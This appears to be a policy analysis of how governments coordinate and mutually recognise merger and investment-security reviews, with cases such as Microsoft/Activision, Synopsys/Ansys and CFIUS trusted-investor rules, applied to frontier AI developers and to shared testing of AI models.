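In January 2022 Microsoft agreed to buy Activision Blizzard, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, for about $69 billion. The CMA, Britain's competition authority, prohibited the deal on 26 April 2023. The European Commission approved it on 15 May, after concluding that Microsoft's proposed licences would fully resolve its concerns (Slaughter and May, 2023). According to Bird & Bird's *The Microsoft/Activision collision*, South Korea, Japan, China, South Africa, Brazil and Saudi Arabia had also cleared the deal, while the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued to stop it.

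The British and European authorities both thought Microsoft's purchase of Activision could harm competition in cloud gaming, in which a game runs on a remote server and is streamed to the player. They disagreed about whether it was enough for Microsoft to offer ten-year licences that would let players stream Activision's games on rival services at no extra charge.

According to Clifford Chance's *Game Over or Game On?* (2023), the CMA objected that the licences suited only cloud services with a particular business model, did not fully cater for subscription services offering many games or for services running on systems other than Windows, and expired after ten years. On the day of the European approval, the CMA said the licences would let Microsoft set the terms of the market for a decade. It respected the Commission's right to a different view but stood by its decision, according to Video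 Games Chronicle's *UK’s regulator says EU is wrong to approve Microsoft’s Activision deal*.

More discussion would probably not have closed this gap, because the authorities disagreed about how far to trust a company to keep its promises under supervision. Microsoft closed it by changing the deal. In August 2023 it agreed that Ubisoft, a French games publisher, would get the cloud streaming rights to Activision's current games and those released over the next 15 years, outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The CMA cleared the new deal on 13 October, 170 days after prohibiting the old one. The licences remained in force in Europe.

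The two authorities' terms did not conflict under the overlap test. One arrangement satisfied both, because streaming rights can be divided by territory. A frontier developer could also divide the right to sell access to its model by territory, but it could not divide the weights themselves this way.

### Synopsys and Ansys

Authorities designed remedies together for Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys. Synopsys makes software for designing chips, and Ansys makes software for simulating how products behave. They competed directly in optical software, photonic software (for devices that transmit information with light) and one type of tool for estimating a chip's power use.

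FTC staff worked closely with the authorities of the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea on the analysis and possible remedies. Under the resulting common solution, Synopsys would sell its optical and photonic tools and Ansys would sell its PowerArtist product, all to Keysight Technologies. The CMA's *Synopsys / Ansys notice of consultation* also names Keysight, or another suitable purchaser, as the buyer of PowerArtist.

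The authorities did not need to decide on the same day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The European Commission approves the deal with conditions |
| 5 March 2025 | The CMA accepts the companies' undertakings |
| 28 May 2025 | The FTC accepts a settlement requiring the sales within ten days of closing |
| Mid-July 2025 | China approves the deal with eight conditions |
| 17 July 2025 | Synopsys completes its purchase of Ansys |
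| 10 October 2025 | Synopsys has every approval it needs for the sales to Keysight |
| 17 October 2025 | Keysight completes its purchase |

The FTC did not list China among its partner authorities. The Synopsys-Ansys deal fell below China's filing thresholds, but the Chinese regulator, SAMR, called it in for review anyway. SAMR's eight conditions included sales of businesses and a duty not to discriminate between customers, according to Caixin Global's *China Approves Synopsys-Ansys Merger With Eight Conditions Amid Post-Sanctions Rebound* (2025). The companies could meet these terms alongside the other authorities' conditions, but SAMR also had to approve Keysight as the buyer of the businesses, and it hadn't done so when Synopsys and Ansys closed their deal.

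On the day they closed their merger, the companies told the FTC that they would miss its ten-day deadline, and they missed it by 82 days. In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, Meador (2025) accused them of bad faith, since they had promised they could obtain every approval and nothing had forced them to close so early. He would have supported seeking civil penalties. But he wrote that the FTC would probably have agreed to terms allowing the delay if the companies had raised it in time, and pointed to two 2020 orders that had allowed a long gap between a merger and the required sale.

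Five authorities had agreed on what to sell and to whom, but a sixth delayed the sale by almost three months because one government's deadline conflicted with another's review. The companies could have avoided this conflict by waiting to close or by negotiating a deadline that ran from the last approval.

### Why security reviews are harder to coordinate

The waiver works in merger control because most of the secrets belong to the companies. In a security review, the decisive evidence may be an intercepted message or a report from an agent, and only the intelligence service that obtained it can release it. Under the EU regulation, states must consider whether their comments on a deal should be classified, and nobody may lower the classification without the originator's written consent. If France warns Spain about a buyer, Spain might therefore be unable to show the warning to the buyer or,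 in some cases, to the officials who will have to draft the conditions.

Competition authorities also publish their reasoning. Microsoft could redesign its deal because it knew why the CMA had rejected the licences. The Chinese order on Manus, by contrast, was one sentence long, and CFIUS publishes only anonymised summaries. A government that doesn't know the reason for another's condition can't tell whether a different term would serve the same purpose. If the United States requires a research team to stay in California, Canada needs to know why. A guarded site in Toronto might satisfy the Americans if they fear foreign spies, but not if they want to keep the expertise at home.

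Governments also face different threats. Selling a software business to a rival can restore competition in many countries at once, but a security condition often protects one country's territory, ministries or supplies, so it may not reassure other governments. The EU's common list of risks, from critical technology to military sites, should narrow the differences between member states, though they can add their own criteria.

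Allied governments have advantages in coordinating that competition authorities lack. Some have exchanged intelligence for decades, and they often worry about the same few buyers. Canada and Germany reached compatible terms for Cohere without a formal procedure, helped by ministers who wanted the deal. Coordination is likely to work best among governments that fear the same outsider, and worst among those that fear becoming dependent on each other.

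### One package for a frontier developer

A group of friendly governments could put most of their conditions into a single package. The EU regulation's list of possible conditions already covers the main subjects, which are governance, access to sensitive technology, cybersecurity, supply and the location of data. CFIUS already requires security officers and outside audits, and Microsoft's agreement with G42 is a model for a contract drafted in consultation with two governments. In 2024 the research institute RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights, which would give officials a common scale. The package below is an illustration that combines such elements, and no government has proposed it.

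| Subject | Common term | What each government keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | One security plan, at the strictest level that any of the governments requires | Secret annexes about particular threats |
| Checks | One auditor whom every government has cleared, and one yearly report | The right to make its own inspections |
| Data | Storage anywhere in an agreed group of countries | Rules for its own classified data |
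| Emergency supply | Reserved shares of computing that add up to less than 100% | The choice of which ministries use its share |
| Later changes | One notice to all governments and one deadline for objections | The right to object |
| Legal deadlines | Time limits that run from the last government's approval | Its own date of decision |

The agreed storage area would do the most to reduce conflicts. The EU list refers to data stored "within the Union". If France, Germany and Spain all use that wording, one data centre in any member state satisfies all three, whereas three national requirements would mean three data centres. The wording is optional, so a state could still require storage on its own territory.

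The main benefit of a single auditor would be lower costs. Suppose a full annual audit costs €1 million, and covering one government's secret annex adds €200,000. Three separate audits with no annexes would cost €3 million a year, while one joint audit with three annexes would cost €1.6 million, saving the developer €1.4 million. The governments would also get one set of findings to discuss instead of three reports that measure different things.

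However, if a shared auditor misses a problem, every government relying on it may miss it too, just as reviewers who rely on the same intelligence can make the same mistake. Governments could reduce this risk by changing the auditor every few years and making unannounced inspections themselves. They would also have to agree on a firm they all trust with the model weights, which would be easier for France and Germany than for the United States and the UAE.

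A rule that the strictest condition applies works only for conditions that set a minimum, such as how long to keep access logs. It fails if one government allows only its own citizens to handle the weights and another wants its own experts to examine them. One of the governments then has to give up its demand, unless the experts accept testing the model without a copy of the weights.

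## Can one government rely on another's review or conditions?

Governments that coordinate their conditions still each carry out a full review. They could save more effort by relying on one another's work, and they can do this to four degrees:

- sharing information, such as a warning about a buyer, while each government still decides alone;
- giving a lighter review to investors, or whole countries, that a government trusts;
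- accepting another body's test of a model or inspection of a site in place of their own;
- accepting another government's conditions on a deal as sufficient and adding none.

Under mutual recognition, governments accept one another's reviews, tests or conditions in place of their own. Allies already share information widely, but that falls short of mutual recognition because the company still has to make every filing. EU member states comment on one another's cases, and in 2025 the United States secured its first commitments on investment security in trade agreements, according to CFIUS.

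### Trusted countries

CFIUS keeps a short list of "excepted foreign states" whose investors face fewer rules. It added Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom in February 2020 and New Zealand in January 2022. These four countries and the United States make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Treasury Department says in *How did Treasury determine the eligible foreign states under the regulations?* that it chose the four for their intelligence and defence ties with the United States.

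Under a regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are not covered investments*, CFIUS cannot review a qualifying investor's purchase of a non-controlling stake in a sensitive business. The investor is also exempt from the mandatory filing rules. But CFIUS can still review any deal that could give the investor control. A qualifying Canadian pension fund could therefore buy 5% of an American frontier developer, with a board seat, without CFIUS review. CFIUS could review a French fund's purchase of the same stake on the same terms, and it could review either fund's purchase of the whole company.

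Incorporation in a listed country isn't enough to qualify. Under the test in FindLaw's *Minimum excepted ownership*, if a company's shares trade mainly on an exchange in the United States or a listed country, owners from those countries must hold a majority of its votes, profits and assets. For other companies the threshold is 80%. Cohere isn't publicly traded, so the 80% threshold applies, and its German alliance could make it harder to meet. Aleph Alpha's shareholders were to receive about 10% of Cohere, and Schwarz's €500 million would buy roughly another 2% at the reported valuation. If all those owners counted as German, investors from other unlisted countries, such as South Korea, could hold only about 8% before Cohere failed the test.

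To stay on the list, a country needs a working screening system. CFIUS considers whether the country can impose conditions on deals, block them and unwind them, and whether it looks for unreported deals, checks that companies keep their promises and can share information with Washington. These factors are guidance, not a legal standard, and the rule in CustomsMobile's *Determinations* lets CFIUS drop a country from the programme whenever it thinks that appropriate. Britain got its status almost two years before its National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022, so trust between the two governments preceded the evidence about British screening.

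CFIUS is relying here on a country's general competence, not on any particular decision. If British ministers clear a Japanese group's purchase of a developer with offices in London and San Francisco, CFIUS gives the buyer no credit for that clearance. Britain's act has no equivalent list of trusted countries, so an American fund that buys more than 25% of a British AI company has to notify ministers like any other buyer.

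### Known investors

The Known Investor programme would extend trust to individual investors. They would give CFIUS information about their owners, directors, funds and government ties before they had a deal to file, so that officials would already have it when they reviewed one. President Trump called for a fast track in February 2025, and the Treasury began a pilot later that year with a small group of frequent filers.

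The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) set out draft entry rules. An investor would need:

- at least three filings with CFIUS in the past three years, and a plan to file again within 12 months;
- no serious breach of a CFIUS agreement in the past five years;
- no director or senior officer who is a national of, or mainly lives in, an "adversary country", a list that includes China and Russia;
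- no equipment from companies on certain American restricted lists, one of which includes Huawei.

The three-filing rule favours large, regular investors. A German retailer buying its first American company could not join, however trustworthy it was.

*US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported in September that the programme was still a pilot and that the Treasury expected to launch it in 2027. Nobody has shown yet that it saves time. The law firm Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report Key Statistics and Trends* notes that the annual report gave no information on the pilot's efficiency. CFIUS cleared 67% of deals in the first stage of review in 2025, compared with about 70% over the five years that the Treasury cites. This is weak evidence either way, because the pilot covered few investors and ran only in the second half of the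 year.

The programme can save only a limited amount of time because it does not change CFIUS's jurisdiction or legal deadlines, and the Treasury says membership does not guarantee any outcome. State-controlled buyers would probably gain the most, because their deals normally go on to the second 45-day stage unless CFIUS finds no harm to security. If early vetting let CFIUS reach that finding sooner, such a buyer could finish in 45 days instead of 90. For now, Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026) advises clients not to rely on "an allied passport".

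Swift and Soh (2026), in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, object that the programme speeds up investors who were already open about their ownership and does nothing about those who hide it. Both work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. Their example is Canyon Bridge, a Delaware-registered fund using Chinese state money, which offered $1.3 billion for the chipmaker Lattice in 2016. President Trump blocked the deal in 2017. Swift and Soh accept that a good fast track could free officials to look harder at riskier deals, so they are in effect arguing for stricter ownership disclosure alongside it.

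A fast track also gives investors something to lobby for. *American National Security for Sale*, by the Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, points out that the United Arab Emirates had reportedly long sought faster CFIUS reviews. The Treasury announced the pilot less than a week after news of MGX's $2 billion deal in the Trump family's digital currency. Emirati investors also file often enough to benefit, submitting 18 notices in 2025, behind only investors from China and Japan.

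The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the President had ordered a fast track ten weeks before that announcement, though after the separate Emirati purchase of a stake in the family's crypto company. Membership would also speed up an investor's review without relaxing the standard for approval. Written entry rules leave less room for favours than case-by-case treatment does, but that argument holds only if outsiders can check that officials apply the rules evenly. They can't at present, because the Treasury keeps the pilot's members secret. The Treasury could publish members' average review times and clearance rates without naming any deal.

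### Shared testing of models

The government institutes that test AI models have the most developed cooperation of this sort. Their network was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they met in Seoul this year and completed their first joint guidance on how to run tests and compare results.

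The network's third joint exercise, published in July 2025, shows why guidance had to come first. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how nine members, not including the United States, tested AI agents. One part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to check whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. AI models graded the agents. One model's grades differed from human reviewers' grades in 23% of cases, and another's differed in 28%.

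Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same two hacking benchmarks on two open models, first with identical settings and then with varied ones. One model did worse as its answers became more random, while the other hardly changed. Faults in the test software turned up in 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed. A government that relied on a foreign test score without knowing the settings could therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is.

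The exercise didn't replace any government's own test. The testers kept the models anonymous and concentrated on methods. Britain and the United States came closer to relying on each other's testing in late 2024, when their institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, but neither government had a legal testing requirement that the other's work could satisfy. In September 2026, by contrast, the United States asked developers to hold models back from British testers.

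California law allows a limited form of reliance. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard counts as meeting the state's reporting duty for as long as it follows that standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California law.

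The federal rule doesn't have to require developers to send the report to California, so the state might not receive the information in it. The provision covers only incident reports made under federal standards. A developer could not satisfy California with a report to the European Commission, and it would still have to publish the safety framework that the state requires.

The EU's AI Act also lets testing bodies in another country carry out the outside checks that some high-risk AI systems need before sale, if the EU has an agreement with that country. Those systems include certain biometric ones, such as facial recognition. The provision does not cover the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

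### Accepting another government's conditions

There is no published case of a government accepting another's conditions on a frontier AI developer in place of its own. Private understandings are possible, since most terms are secret, but even Canada and Germany each negotiated their own terms with Cohere.

The nearest American rule concerns outbound investment. The Treasury can exempt certain investments in a country after weighing factors that include whether that country has its own power to restrict investment in sensitive technology. The Treasury Department's *Factors for Designation Under 850.501g* lists AI among those technologies. This would let Washington rely on an ally's investment controls, but the rule does not cover a developer's promises.

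Merger control is a closer comparison. Britain's CMA said in 2025 that it might leave a global merger alone if other authorities' remedies were likely to fix the harm in Britain. If the CMA opened no case, the company would have one fewer set of terms to negotiate. The CMA can do this because a foreign remedy, such as the sale of a business, often restores competition in Britain as well.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that each country regulate its own frontier developers, that an international agency certify the national regulatory systems, and that countries without certification be barred from importing advanced AI chips. One country's approval would then carry weight in others, because the same agency would have checked all their regulatory systems.

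The plan depends on chips remaining the main constraint on building frontier models. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, and the US Treasury has since proposed dropping the computing thresholds in its outbound rules. Certified countries would also have to trust the chip suppliers' governments to keep allowing sales, which is harder after the June 2026 letter to Anthropic cut off both allies and rivals.

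### Drug factories

American and European regulators have accepted one another's inspections of drug factories since November 2017. They first agreed to do so in 1998, but that agreement never became fully operational. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assessed each national inspectorate separately, starting with those of eight EU member states and approving the last one in July 2019.

The agreement ended some duplication. European importers no longer have to retest batches of medicine that an American factory has already tested. When the pandemic stopped most of the FDA's foreign inspections in March 2020, European reports partly replaced them. The regulators also hoped to free inspectors to visit factories in countries such as India and China. It is hard to tell from the figures whether they succeeded, because the pandemic began only eight months after the last member state joined.

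The regulators at first left difficult products, including vaccines, out of the agreement, and each kept the right to inspect factories itself. They also recognised inspectorates rather than individual factories. Recognising testing institutes in the same way would suit AI, because a certificate for a particular model would be out of date within months, while an institute that tests models well this year will probably still do so next year.

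### Aircraft before and after the 737 MAX

Under a US-EU agreement in force since 2011, the aviation authority where an aircraft was designed does most of the certification work. The other authority then validates the result, concentrating on new or risky features. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved it later the same month.

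Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software had pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that the FAA had not been fully aware of how the software worked. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. EASA had therefore relied on an agency that relied on the manufacturer, and could not tell from the certificate how weak that chain was.

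EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX a day before the FAA did. It then refused to delegate any of the review of Boeing's changes and flew its own tests. It let the MAX return in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA did, and added its own conditions, including a ban on some high-precision landing approaches. Afterwards it said it would examine American designs more closely.

The agreement survived, but EASA quickly reduced its reliance on the FAA. It could do so because it still employed engineers who could examine a flight-control system in detail. Governments without such engineers could only choose which of the two agencies to follow. A country that accepted foreign tests of AI models and closed its own institute would be in the same position.

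### Objections

A government can rely on another's factual findings and still make its own decision. If Canadian inspectors report that a laboratory in Toronto guards its weights properly, British ministers can accept the report and still block the buyer. Many officials would say that a government can't hand responsibility for national security to anyone else. American law partly supports them, since CFIUS must judge each deal case by case and could not clear one merely because the British government had. But governments do give up some security decisions when they trust the other side enough, as the United States did when it gave up its power over minority stakes from four countries.

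Companies might also look for the weakest reviewer. Suppose three authorities would catch a dangerous buyer 80%, 70% and 50% of the time. If the buyer must pass all three and they work independently, it gets through 3% of the time. If one approval counts everywhere and the buyer can choose the reviewer, it gets through 50% of the time. The drug and aircraft agreements prevent this by assigning reviewers by location, so a French factory can't ask for an Italian inspector. An AI agreement could likewise assign each laboratory to the authority where it is located. That would help only if every authority had passed a strict entry test, because even the best of the three would miss one dangerous buyer in five. Developers can also relocate more easily than factories, as Manus did, so the agreement would need a rule for companies that move shortly before a sale.

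Secret evidence already hampers coordination and is harder to deal with, because Ottawa can't test a claim if Washington won't share the evidence behind it. Governments could limit recognition to matters that inspectors can check openly, such as ownership records, access logs and test results, and each could judge a buyer's intentions for itself. Close intelligence partners could share more. Each government would still need a right to refuse without giving reasons, so a company could pass every shared check and still lose the deal.

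Rivals present a different problem, because a rival may misuse whatever it learns during an inspection. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology without trusting each other, by limiting what each side could see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory and could first inspect the aircraft to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors. They consider methods for verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols, the safest subjects for such cooperation. Cooperating on either would still be far from accepting a rival's approval of a deal.

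### An agreement between two allies

A workable agreement would need equal standards, so that an approval means the same thing in both countries, and audit rights, so that each government could check the evidence behind the other's reports. It would also need to let either government withdraw and set out what happens to deals already approved.

Suppose a Japanese group buys a developer with laboratories in London and Toronto, and Britain considers accepting Canada's conditions on the Toronto laboratory.

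| Canadian condition | Could Britain accept it as sufficient? |
|---|---|
| Protect the weights to an agreed security level | Yes; theft in Toronto would harm both countries |
| Yearly audit of the Toronto laboratory | Yes, if British officials can also inspect |
| Security checks on staff who handle the weights | Probably; the two already share intelligence |
| Reserve computing for Canadian ministries | No; Britain gets nothing from it |
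| Keep jobs and a headquarters in Canada | No; it serves Canada's economy only |

A government can rely on another's conditions to protect something both governments value, but not to secure benefits for its own country. For example, Britain would still write its own supply terms for the London laboratory.

Britain could use California's method to make the accepted terms enforceable. Britain's final order would require the buyer to obey Canada's weight-security terms, so that a breach in Toronto also broke British law. Canada would do the same for Britain's terms. Both governments can already impose binding terms, and could try this on a single deal before negotiating a general agreement.

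Either government could withdraw from the arrangement with, say, 90 days' notice, or at once after a serious failure, as EASA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Existing approvals should remain valid after a withdrawal, with the withdrawing government's inspectors taking over the checks. Otherwise a buyer could lose a company it had paid for because of an unrelated dispute between the two governments.

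### The United States and China

The same agreement between Washington and Beijing would fail at the start. China's release tests include many questions about political content, and American officials could not use those questions to judge a model's hacking ability. Audit rights would let a rival's inspectors into the laboratories that each government most wants to protect, and withdrawing from the agreement would not erase what they had learned about how a model was trained. No inspection can resolve the objection that a deal would strengthen the other country, which both governments raised in different ways over Manus.

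The United States and China could compare tests of open-weight models more safely, because anybody can download the weights. American testers have already assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Chinese testers could do the same with an American open model. The two could agree on the number and length of attempts and the grading rules, while each kept its own questions secret. Bucknall and colleagues warn that questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can reveal sensitive information.

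Such a protocol would let each side understand the other's published scores, but neither would have to accept a score in place of its own test. The two governments would still review closed models, purchases and investment stakes separately.
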